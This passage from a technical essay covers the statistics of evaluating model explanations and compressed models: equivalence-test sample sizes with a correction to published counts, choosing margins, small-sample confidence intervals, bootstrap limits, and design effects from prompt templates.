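| 1.5 points | 29,600 | 41,000 |

The handbook formula overestimates the number of items needed when the true difference isn't zero. Once the true difference is half the margin, nearly all failures happen at the nearer limit of the equivalence range, but the formula still allows for failures at both limits. Even without this overestimate, the number of items needed grows very quickly as the true difference approaches the margin. If the true difference equals the margin, no sample is large enough, because the test should then pass at most 5% of the time.

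The margin therefore has to be well above the expected difference. The median net difference in Singh's atlas of compressed models was 2.2 points. Some of that is noise from small test sets, but for many of those pairs a claim of equivalence to within two points may be false.

One mistake in these calculations is to shift the equivalence limits by the expected difference. PSI AIMS's *Sample Size for Equivalence Trials in SAS* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial with an expected difference of 1%, limits of ±5% and a standard deviation of 10%. The handbook's answer, which CUHK's *Sample Size Calculator* reproduces, is 108 patients per group. Entering the limits as −4% and +6% puts the expected difference back in the middle of the range, which lowers the answer to 70, but PSI AIMS warns that this is wrong.

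### The published counts and a correction to them

Singh published the most useful tables for paired right-or-wrong results, converting the flip rates in the atlas into numbers of items. At 12%, the median flip rate across all 1,707 pairs, Singh calculated that a test needs 1,855 items for a two-point margin, an assumed true difference of zero and a stated power of 80%. The derivation above gives 2,570 items for the same inputs.

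The discrepancy arises because Singh's formula uses $z_{1-\beta}$, which is 0.842 for 80% power, where the derivation has $z_{1-\beta/2}$, which is 1.282. With 0.842, the observed difference is too high 20% of the time and too low another 20%. An equally accurate explanation therefore fails 40% of the time, so the published counts give a power of about 60%. Multiplying them by 1.39 restores the intended 80%.

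Several independent calculations agree with the correction. The handbook formula uses $z_{1-\beta/2}$. CUHK's worked example from the handbook, with a variance of 0.01 and a margin of 0.05, gives 35 subjects instead of the 25 that $z_{1-\beta}$ would give. PSI AIMS uses SAS to plan a test of tablet weights with a standard deviation of 50 mg and a margin of 20 mg, and gets 55 tablets instead of 39. The power formula for paired data in the statistics package TOSTER (*R/powerTOSTpaired.R*) gives 60% power for Singh's 1,855 items.

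The two terms are easy to confuse because each is correct in some settings. Zarathu's formula for a one-sided test, also from the handbook, uses $z_{1-\beta}$. The forum post *Sample size, alpha, beta, beta/2 and that all* (Detlew, 2012) treats all such formulas as approximations that provide a starting value. The more reliable method is to choose a sample size, calculate its power and adjust the size until the power is high enough.

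The table below gives Singh's median counts for some of the benchmarks, with corrected counts for three margins.

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Published count, 2 points | Corrected, 1 point | Corrected, 2 points | Corrected, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 2,880 | 720 | 320 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 4,150 | 1,040 | 460 |
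| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 6,560 | 1,640 | 730 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 11,990 | 3,000 | 1,330 |
| All 1,707 pairs | 12.0% | 1,855 | 10,280 | 2,570 | 1,140 |

The correction multiplies every count by the same factor, so it doesn't change Singh's main finding from these tables, which is that the number of items needed depends on how many answers flip rather than how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU (the original models' median accuracy is 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU), but it needs about a third as many items because far fewer of its answers flip. Treating the two runs as independent samples would hide the effect of flips and require 3.6 times as many MMLU items.

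A task's difficulty limits the flip rate. If both models get 98% of items right, at most 4% can flip, and a test with a two-point margin needs at most about 860 items. If the original model gets only half the items right, its accuracy puts no limit on the flip rate.

Even for compressed models, a benchmark's median flip rate can be far too low to plan with. Singh compared two compressed versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 GSM8K items and found that 17.7% flipped, more than twice the benchmark's median. At that rate, a two-point margin would need about 3,780 items, compared with 1,640 at the median. A researcher could measure the explanation's own flip rate on a separate pilot sample and allow for the true rate being higher. For a cautious plan, Singh recommends the upper quartile of the flip rates, which is 22.5% in the pooled data and gives a corrected count of about 4,820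 items.

#### Detecting a difference compared with ruling one out

With the correction, showing equivalence within a margin takes more items than detecting a difference as large as the margin, whereas Singh says it takes fewer. In Miller's formula, the number of items needed to detect a difference with a two-sided test at 80% power is about 7.85 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. With a 12% flip rate, detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,355 items, while showing equivalence within two points takes 2,570. In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, and showing equivalence within three points would take about 1,058.

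Detecting a difference and showing equivalence require nearly the same number of items when the difference and the margin are the same size. In practice, showing equivalence tends to require many more, because the differences people hope to detect are often large and the margins they would accept are small.

In Singh's audit of published compression claims, the correction changes only the borderline case, which is the paper on the compression method GPTQ. That paper reported 1,838 items. Singh estimated that it needed between 1,364 and 4,328, for flip rates in the middle half of comparable pairs. The corrected range is about 1,890 to 6,000, so 1,838 items are too few at any of those rates. The shares of atlas pairs that passed the equivalence test do not change, because they came from running the test, not from the planning formula.

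### When one side is enough

A *non-inferiority test* uses only the first of the two tests, which checks that the explanation is not worse by more than the margin. It succeeds when the lower end of the 90% interval is above $-m$. If the true difference is zero, the test fails only when the estimate falls too far below zero, so $z_{1-\beta}$ is the right term and Singh's published counts are correct for this test. The pooled median of 1,855 items gives 80% power with a two-point margin.

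This is usually the right test for a compressed model, or for a replacement model that someone wants only because it takes less compute to run, since hardly anyone minds if the new model answers more questions correctly.

An explanation's accuracy usually has to be neither much lower nor much higher than the original model's. If it is five points more accurate, it gets some items right that the model gets wrong, and anyone using it to predict the model's mistakes will miss those. This could plausibly happen with a circuit for the Mary and John task. The full network contains attention heads, called negative mover heads, that push against the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out might favour that name more strongly than the network does. Shi and colleagues mention these heads as an example of the complex mechanisms that may explain why removing more connections from the task's circuit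 did not steadily worsen its faithfulness.

A one-sided test is enough when the researcher has kept only items that the original model gets right, because the explanation cannot then score higher. But the formula above does not help in that case, because a true difference of zero would mean that no answers flip. The researcher instead has to work out how many items are needed to show that failures are rare.

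An explanation can pass both sides of a two-point equivalence test on 2,570 items and still have a 12% flip rate. On about 308 of those items, either the explanation or the original model is right and the other is wrong. The test supports only the claim that their average accuracies are within two points of each other, so the flip rate should be reported with the result.

### How to justify a margin

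The number of items needed depends heavily on the margin, and a researcher can make almost any sample look adequate by choosing a wide enough margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that route text through their parts differently. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in average loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. To check that the test can tell models apart, the paper also includes a router that it treats as genuinely different. The 90% interval for that router's difference in loss runs from −0.041 to −0.025, so the router fails at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the widest margin in the paper. A margin is too wide if it accepts a known difference of the kind the researcher cares about.

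*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) bases its margin on a difference that matters. It tests whether eight models perform alike, using a margin of five points because the gap between those models and a better group was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of three and seven points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) instead bases its margin on the precision of its measurements. The margin is three points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. Human disagreement is a reasonable guide where people do the scoring, but it has no obvious counterpart when the right answer is always clear.

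For a narrow task, the margin can similarly be compared with the original model's advantage over chance. Guessing between Mary and John is right half the time, so an original model with 90% accuracy is 40 points better than chance. A ten-point margin would let an explanation lose a quarter of that advantage, and a two-point margin would let it lose a twentieth. The acceptable loss still depends on what the explanation is for.

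Equivalence margins vary widely in published work. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, uses a margin of ten points to match the width of its difficulty bands. All 12 models tested were equivalent across the two languages by that standard, although McNemar's test found differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. Ten points may be suitable for checking that puzzles stay in the same difficulty band after translation, but it would be hard to defend for a claim that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour.

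Interpretability researchers have also begun to use equivalence tests. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one to compare two kinds of probe, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal state. The margin is a difference of 0.03 in correlation, twice a tolerance that the paper set empirically for comparing layers. The sample size is ten because the test compares the probes across ten networks, and adding more text for each network would not increase it.

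*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) illustrates two ways an equivalence test can pass and still be weak. It reports equivalence within five points from only three run-level averages per condition. A paired test on the 5,000 individual results would have been stronger, but no record was kept linking them across conditions, and the paper describes its equivalence claim as suggestive. The five-point margin is also the paper's threshold elsewhere for a preference effect, so, as it acknowledges, an effect at that threshold is compatible with a finding of equivalence.

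### Choosing the margin after seeing the result

If a researcher sets the margin just beyond the ends of the confidence interval, the test always passes. Campbell and Gustafson give the example of an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and a margin of 0.51. The 5% limit on false claims of equivalence then no longer holds, because it requires the margin to be independent of the data. The error rate rises as the margin becomes more closely related to the data.

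A margin chosen after a trial can still be independent of the result. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of an inhaled insulin that had declared no non-inferiority margin and failed to show that the drug was better than the alternative. The US drug regulator accepted that the drug was not inferior, because the upper end of the interval was 0.3, below the existing standard margin of 0.4 for insulins. A margin declared in advance can also be a poor one. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their declared margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. The regulator's advisers judged the margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

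Singh's audit shows that using results as margins can also make a test too strict. Without declared margins to use, Singh set each source's margin to the largest loss it had reported. The number of claims with too few items rose from one to five, because sources with smaller losses got smaller margins and so appeared to need more items. Singh later withdrew this analysis and returned to the preregistered two-point margin.

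Campbell and Gustafson quote European drug regulators' guidance, which lets researchers narrow the margin they had declared if the confidence interval still fits inside it, but not widen the margin to fit the interval. They point out that this could reward researchers for declaring the widest possible margin and shrinking it afterwards. They also cite the statistician Tie-Hua Ng's objection that if the margin is as narrow as the data allow, an identical second study would confirm the finding only about half the time.

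Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should usually stop testing against a fixed margin and report the bound itself. In a shorter article, they write that where a natural margin does not exist, "no expert or convention can make one appear". In the running example, the 90% interval runs from −4.0 to +4.0 points, so the bound is about 4.0. A bound computed this way exceeds the size of the true difference in at least 95% of repeated samples. A reader can then accept the explanation if they can tolerate a five-point difference, but not if they can tolerate only two.

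Campbell and Gustafson had earlier objected that such a bound lacks the formality of an equivalence test, because the hypothesis it rejects depends on the data. Koobs and Koning reply that the guarantee on the bound is just as formal and more useful for making decisions. That seems right for most explanations, because their users will have different tolerances. But the guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance, rather than calculating bounds at many levels and picking the most attractive one.

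Koobs and Koning offer a way to choose the margin after seeing the data, based on *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. They calculate an e-value for every possible margin and report the smallest margin at which it reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. Varying $\alpha$ gives a curve of margins. The curve stays valid when someone uses the data to pick a point on it, although the guarantee is then about an average over the chosen levels of $\alpha$.

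*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports ordinary bounds, which it calls "exclusion bounds" and does not treat as declarations of equivalence. For one comparison with 33 observations, the data could exclude only differences larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper describes that result as inconclusive.

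## Which error bars hold up on small samples?

The equivalence tests described so far estimate a standard error from the data and treat the observed difference as normally distributed. Both steps can fail on small test sets, and they fail worst when an explanation does well. If an explanation gives the same output as the original model on all 50 test items, the estimated agreement rate is 1, so the standard error $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ is zero and the textbook 95% interval contains only 100%. But an explanation that agrees with the model on only 95% of the population would still match it on all 50 items about 8% of the time.

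TOST has the same problem. If no answers flip in the sample, the estimated standard error of the net difference is zero, so the test passes at any margin, whether the sample has ten items or ten thousand. This is an exception to the rule that a smaller sample makes a pass less likely.

### Intervals for a single rate

Suppose the two models agree on $k$ of $n$ items, and let $\hat p = k/n$. The textbook interval is $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 49 agreements out of 50, it runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which includes impossible values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give the condition under which the interval passes 100%, which for 50 items is an observed agreement above 92.9%.

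Three other intervals avoid these problems. The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of $\hat p$, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself instead of from $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

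When all $n$ items agree, the lower end is $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 92.9% for 50 items.

The *exact interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses binomial probabilities with no normal approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more agreements would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. For 50 out of 50, the lower end solves $p^{50} = 0.025$, which again gives 92.9%, and the upper end is 100%. In general, both ends are percentiles of beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. The lower end is the 2.5th percentile of Beta$(k,\, n-k+1)$, and the upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta$(k+1,\, n-k)$.

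The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before anyone sees the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the distribution after seeing the data is Beta$(1+k,\, 1+n-k)$, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The software library SciPy computes all three intervals in a line or two of code.

| Method | 50 of 50 agree | 49 of 50 agree | 176 of 200 agree |
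|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 100% to 100% | 94.1% to 101.9% | 83.5% to 92.5% |
| Wilson | 92.9% to 100% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 82.8% to 91.8% |
| Exact | 92.9% to 100% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 82.7% to 92.2% |
| Bayesian | 93.0% to 99.95% | 89.6% to 99.5% | 82.8% to 91.8% |

The last column shows the running example, where 24 of the 200 answers flip and the choice of method changes each end of the interval by less than one percentage point. In the first two columns, the textbook interval is seriously wrong, while the other three are nearly the same.

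The Bayesian interval cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end, so it can never include 100%, even for an explanation that is a perfect copy. The shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability can include it, and for 50 out of 50 it runs from 94.3% to 100%.

### How often the intervals are right

The *coverage* of a method is the share of its intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Bowyer and colleagues measured it by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items each for every accuracy.

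The textbook 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 items. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 87% at 30 items, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. At 3 items, half of all datasets contain only right answers or only wrong ones, which gives the interval zero width. Coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so it covered the true value more than 95% of the time.

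The Bayesian intervals were guaranteed to have the right coverage on average, because the analysis used the same uniform prior that had generated the accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on very small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the samples grew.

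Coverage averaged over all accuracies also understates how often the textbook interval fails for a good explanation. Suppose the true agreement rate is 99% and the researcher tests 100 items. About 37% of such samples contain no disagreement, and for these the textbook interval has zero width at 100% and misses the true rate. It therefore contains the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with about 92% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and about 98% for the exact interval.

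Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact one because those intervals are narrower and still reach the stated coverage on average. That recommendation is sensible for ranking models on a benchmark. For a claim that an explanation agrees with the model almost everywhere, the exact interval seems the better choice, because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and a slightly low lower bound does little harm.

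All of these intervals assume independent items with a common success rate. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution allows, especially when models act as agents. In that case, even the exact interval is too narrow.

### The case for the textbook formula

Miller recommends normal-theory standard errors, partly because the same simple approach extends to paired comparisons and groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that these methods work well on benchmarks with thousands of items. Both papers call for error bars on every evaluation and favour comparing two models on the same questions.

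The disagreement is about test sets of a few hundred items or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the small-sample methods for every test set, because they are no worse on large samples and take negligible extra computation. They deliberately give no threshold above which the textbook formula becomes safe. They also note that many large benchmarks consist of small subtasks, so the total number of items can be misleading.

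The dispute over the textbook interval narrows if one counts the items on which the explanation and the model disagree, instead of all the items. The job-search company Indeed simulated a classifier with 70% accuracy. With 200 inputs and five runs of each, the textbook interval, which uses a normal approximation, had 94.7% coverage, indistinguishable from 95% given the simulation's own noise. Such a classifier makes enough errors to estimate the variance well. But if the true agreement rate is 99%, even 1,000 items contain only about ten disagreements, and the interval still has only about 93% coverage. The textbook interval is reasonable for an explanation that disagrees with the model on dozens of test items, but the exact interval is safer when they disagree on only a handful.

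### Comparing two models on the same items

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, in which two models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. All the non-Bayesian methods, including the textbook paired interval, fell well short of their stated coverage on small samples. The textbook paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the two models had the same true accuracy, but it did worse than the Bayesian one as their accuracies moved apart.

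The usual small-sample correction, replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, does not solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues tried this for two models tested on separate questions. Coverage improved, but the intervals became too wide to be useful. A larger multiplier also has no effect when the estimated standard error is zero.

The recommended paired method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from a prior. It weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed table of results, resamples the combinations in proportion to those weights, and takes percentiles of the difference in accuracy. The prior suits two ordinary language models better than an explanation and the model it explains, because its average correlation is one third and it gives a correlation above 0.9 only about a 2% chance. If the explanation closely matched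 the model, few of the 10,000 draws would carry much weight, so a user would need many more.

A simpler method adapts one that Bowyer and colleagues use for a different four-cell table, the counts of true and false positives and negatives behind an F1 score. It adds one to each count in the paired table (both right, only the original right, only the explanation right, both wrong) and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several shares that sum to one. It then draws a few thousand sets of shares from that distribution, calculates the net difference for each, and uses percentiles of those differences as the ends of the error bar.

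In the running example, this gives an interval of about ±4.9 points, close to the textbook ±4.8. If 50 items produce no flips, it gives ±5.5 points, while the textbook interval has zero width. The 90% version of that no-flip interval, which corresponds to TOST, is ±4.3 points, so 50 items without a flip would support a five-point margin but not a two-point one.

The methods can also give different answers about whether there is a difference. In the example where the original model was right on all four disagreements in 50 items, McNemar's exact test found no significant difference, but the textbook 95% interval for the net difference runs from −15.5 to −0.5 points, which excludes zero. The Dirichlet interval just includes zero, because that method leaves a 3.1% probability that the explanation is more accurate than the original.

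This method is cautious when the explanation is good, because adding one to every cell amounts to a prior in which half of all items flip on average. The effect is negligible with 500 items but large with ten, where a sample with no flips gives a 90% interval of ±16 points.

### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the test items themselves. The basic version has four steps:

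1. From the $n$ tested items, draw $n$ at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the metric on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

The bootstrap works for almost any metric, including those with no convenient formula for the standard error, which is Indeed's main argument for using it by default. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated. For plain accuracy, the choice between bootstrap and normal intervals hardly matters at moderate sample sizes. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, the bootstrap interval was 5.92 points wide on average and the normal interval 5.94.

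A bootstrap that compares two models has to draw both models' results for each sampled item, to keep them paired. A study used a paired bootstrap to compare answers with and without written reasoning on 1,351 mathematics questions. One eight-billion-parameter model was 1.0 point less accurate with reasoning, with an interval from −1.6 to −0.4.

When items come in clusters, such as prompts from one template, the bootstrap should draw whole clusters and keep every item in them. Indeed tested this on repeated runs, treating each input as a cluster of its runs. With 200 inputs and five runs each, drawing whole clusters gave 95.2% coverage. Also resampling the runs within each drawn input counted the run-to-run noise twice, which raised coverage to 98.9% and made the intervals about 30% wider.

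Replacing the five runs with their most common answer, then resampling the inputs, gave intervals with zero coverage. The most common answer is right more often than a single run is, so the intervals estimated the accuracy of the most common answer instead of the accuracy of a single run. In a simplified case with two possible answers, if a single run is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right about 78% of the time.

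Indeed's simulations used at least 100 clusters, and a narrow task may have far fewer templates. Indeed cites Field and Welsh, who found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance when there were few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage.

With four templates, for example, bootstrapping over templates can produce only 35 different resamples, however many prompts each template generates. If the template averages are roughly normally distributed, the bootstrap interval will be about half as wide as it should be.

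#### When failures are rare

A bootstrap resample can contain only results already observed. If the explanation agreed with the original model on all 50 items, every resample also shows perfect agreement, so the interval has zero width no matter how many resamples the researcher draws.

With one disagreement in $n$ items, the probability that a bootstrap resample omits it is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is 36.4% for 50 items and approaches 36.8% as $n$ grows. More than a third of the resamples therefore show perfect agreement, so the bootstrap interval always extends to 100%. For 49 agreements out of 50, the bootstrap interval is 94% to 100%, while the exact interval starts at 89.4%. If the true agreement rate is 98%, the bootstrap interval from 50 items contains it about 64% of the time, no better than the textbook interval.

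Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, report intervals like this and label them correctly. They gave six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, 288 pairs of problems that asked them to choose the right physics experiment. In each pair, changing the image changed the correct choice. When asked for an immediate answer, four of the six models did not get both problems right in any pair.

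The bootstrap, which resampled 144 whole families of related problems, gave each of these four models an interval from 0% to 0%. Saha and colleagues call this "a degenerate empirical bootstrap result" and say it does not mean the true rate is certainly zero. The exact interval for no successes in 144 families runs from 0% to 2.5%.

The other two models each solved one pair, or 0.3%, with a bootstrap interval from 0% to 1.0%. The upper end comes from resamples that drew the successful family three times. The exact interval for one successful family in 144 reaches 3.8%.

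#### Corrected bootstraps

The best-known correction is the *bias-corrected and accelerated* bootstrap, or BCa, which Efron published in 1987. It uses the same resamples but takes different percentiles, adjusted for bias and skew in the estimate. In Indeed's simulations, it made no measurable difference for accuracy but brought a small, consistent improvement for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

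The test of the corrected bootstrap is little evidence for its use on small samples, because it included no samples smaller than 100 inputs and was run at an accuracy where the ordinary bootstrap already worked. Bowyer and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, because the bootstrap they found inadequate was the uncorrected one.

BCa cannot help when there are no disagreements, because every resample gives the same estimate and so every percentile is the same. With one disagreement in 50, the result depends on how ties are counted. The correction uses the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate, but 37% of the resamples tie with it. Counting half of the ties as below gives a lower end of about 90%, close to the exact interval, while counting all of them gives 94%, the same as no correction. For right-or-wrong scores, the exact interval is simpler and avoids this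 arbitrary choice.

### What 50, 100 and 512 prompts can support

The next table gives exact 95% intervals for agreement rates of about 98%, 90% and 50%, assuming independent prompts. Recent checks of replacement models used 50 and 100 prompts, and the row for 512 shows how much a larger sample would narrow the intervals.

| Prompts | About 98% agree | About 90% agree | 50% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
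| 50 | 89.4% to 99.9% | 78.2% to 96.7% | 35.5% to 64.5% |
| 100 | 93.0% to 99.8% | 82.4% to 95.1% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 512 | 96.4% to 99.1% | 87.1% to 92.5% | 45.6% to 54.4% |

Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three memory operations (writing a fact, managing stored facts and reading them back) and averaged the results. The 98.7% agreement of their 0.6-billion-parameter replacement model therefore corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. They give bootstrap intervals for the effects of their ablations but not for this agreement rate.

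The exact interval is 95.3% to 99.8%, whereas the textbook interval would be 96.8% to 100.5%. The sample therefore supports the claim that the replacement agrees with the model on at least 95% of such prompts, but not 99%.

The evidence for any single operation is weaker. If both mismatches came from the same operation, its score would be 48 out of 50 and the lower end of its interval would be 86.3%. For an operation with no mismatches, the lower end would be 92.9%.

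Mao and colleagues also describe one type of transcoder as equal to or slightly better than another, based on 98.7% agreement (148 matches) against 97.3% (146 matches). The interval for the second, 93.3% to 99.3%, overlaps the first almost completely. Their broader argument still holds, because it only requires the small model's replacement to be good enough to rule out poor quality as the explanation for the missing circuits. Agreement of 95% would probably be enough for that.

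The replacement score of 0.617 that Zhuo and colleagues report on 100 prompts requires a different kind of interval, because it is an average of graded scores, not an agreement rate. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify this score as a measure of reconstruction, separate from how well the whole replacement model matches the original.

Zhuo and colleagues report no error bars for the score, but its range limits the uncertainty. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.617 has a standard deviation of at most 0.486, so the 95% interval is at most about ±0.095. The real interval is probably much narrower, because the scores are unlikely to be all zeros and ones.

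The paper's main comparison is between two ways of allocating active features across layers, which scored 0.617 and 0.577 on the same 100 prompts. The difference of 0.040 is distinguishable from zero if the prompt-by-prompt differences have a standard deviation below about 0.20, which seems likely for two similar transcoders. The completeness scores differ by only 0.008, so their prompt-by-prompt differences would need a standard deviation below about 0.04. A paired bootstrap over the 100 prompts would test both differences, and it suits these data well because graded scores are rarely all the same.

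The 95% interval for the average of any graded score is about ±0.28 standard deviations with 50 prompts, ±0.20 with 100 and ±0.09 with 512. A sample of 512 is therefore large enough to estimate an average well, but the average doesn't show how often the replacement goes badly wrong on individual prompts.

Tests of interventions can be smaller still. *DifFRACT*, which studies an image generator, inverted a feature that, according to its explanation, suppresses cat features when the prompt mentions a dog. If the explanation is right, this alone should not produce a cat, and none appeared in 36 images. Both the textbook formula and the bootstrap would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the exact interval reaches 9.7%. The images came from only 12 scenes, each with three random seeds. If the seeds for a scene tend to give the same result, the evidence is closer to zero cats in 12 scenes, and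 the upper end rises to 26%.

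## How many independent items does a narrow task contain?

The usual formulas for error bars and sample sizes assume independent items, but prompts from one template often aren't independent. The 3.96 million prompts that one Mary and John template can generate differ only in their names, places and objects. If an explanation mishandles that sentence structure, it will probably fail on many of the prompts. Thousands of prompts may therefore contain only a few dozen independent items.

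### Correlation within a template

A *cluster* is a group of items that tend to succeed or fail together, such as prompts from one template. The *within-cluster correlation*, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in item scores that comes from differences between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, knowing a prompt's template gives no information about its result. If $\rho$ is 1, all prompts from a template give the same result, so a second prompt adds no information. Even a small $\rho$ can reflect large differences between templates. With an average accuracy of 90%, a $\rho$ of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

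Suppose each cluster has $m$ items and each score has variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of the scores in one cluster has $m$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the cluster's average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, so error bars grow by its square root. When clusters differ in size, using the average size for $m$ is a reasonable approximation. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

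$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 prompts from 8 templates, the number of prompts per template, $m$, is 125. If the within-template correlation $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 124 \times 0.1 = 13.4$, and the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 75 independent items. Adding more prompts per template raises the effective sample size towards a limit of the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is 80 here.

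| Prompts from 8 templates | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.9 | 42 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 13.4 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 125.9 | 79 |

Spreading 1,000 prompts over 100 templates instead would give an effective sample size of 526. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn economists in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that large clusters can be a problem even when the correlation is very low. With 10,000 prompts from 8 templates, a $\rho$ of only 0.01 gives a design effect of 13.5.

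If the 200 items in the running example came from 8 templates with a $\rho$ of 0.1, the 90% interval for the net difference would widen from ±4.0 to ±7.4 points, and the explanation would no longer pass with a five-point margin. A two-point margin needs 2,570 independent items. With the same $\rho$, matching that would take about 490 templates with ten prompts each, and at least 257 templates no matter how many prompts each one generates.

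The relevant $\rho$ is the correlation of whatever quantity the researcher averages. For the net difference, this is the item-by-item difference between the two models. A template that is equally hard for both models makes their accuracies cluster but has little effect on the difference. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows how much the choice of quantity can matter. In a dataset of 1,000 clustered rows, the precision was equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. A researcher therefore cannot take $\rho$ from published accuracy data and apply it to an explanation's agreement rate.

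*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that putting the effective sample size into an exact interval is only an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own success rate. If the explanation and the model agreed on all 50 prompts, and the prompts came from five templates with a $\rho$ of 0.1, the approximation would reduce the interval's lower bound from 92.9% to about 87%. But a sample with no disagreements has no variation from which to estimate $\rho$, so the researcher has to assume a value or estimate it from other data.

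### The clustered standard error

When there are enough clusters, the data can supply the correction. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences that doesn't need a value for $\rho$. Let $D_i$ be the +1, −1 or 0 that item $i$ scores in McNemar's test, and let $\bar D$ be the average of these values, which is the net difference. Its clustered standard error is

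$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \bar D)\Bigr)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring, so deviations in opposite directions cancel and those in the same direction accumulate.

Suppose the running example has 8 templates with 25 items each. The explanation loses 6 items on each of two templates, gains 6 on each of two others and matches the original on the rest. The template totals are −6, −6, +6, +6 and four zeros, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{144}/200$, or 6.0 points. The ordinary formula gives 2.4 points because it ignores which template each flip came from.

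Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions about each passage. MGSM contains school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. In the table, the design effect is the square of Miller's ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors, and the last column is the inverse of the design effect.

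| Benchmark | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Design effect | Effective share of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 3.05 | 9.3 | 11% |
| MGSM | 1.88 | 3.5 | 28% |
| RACE-H | 1.10 | 1.2 | 83% |

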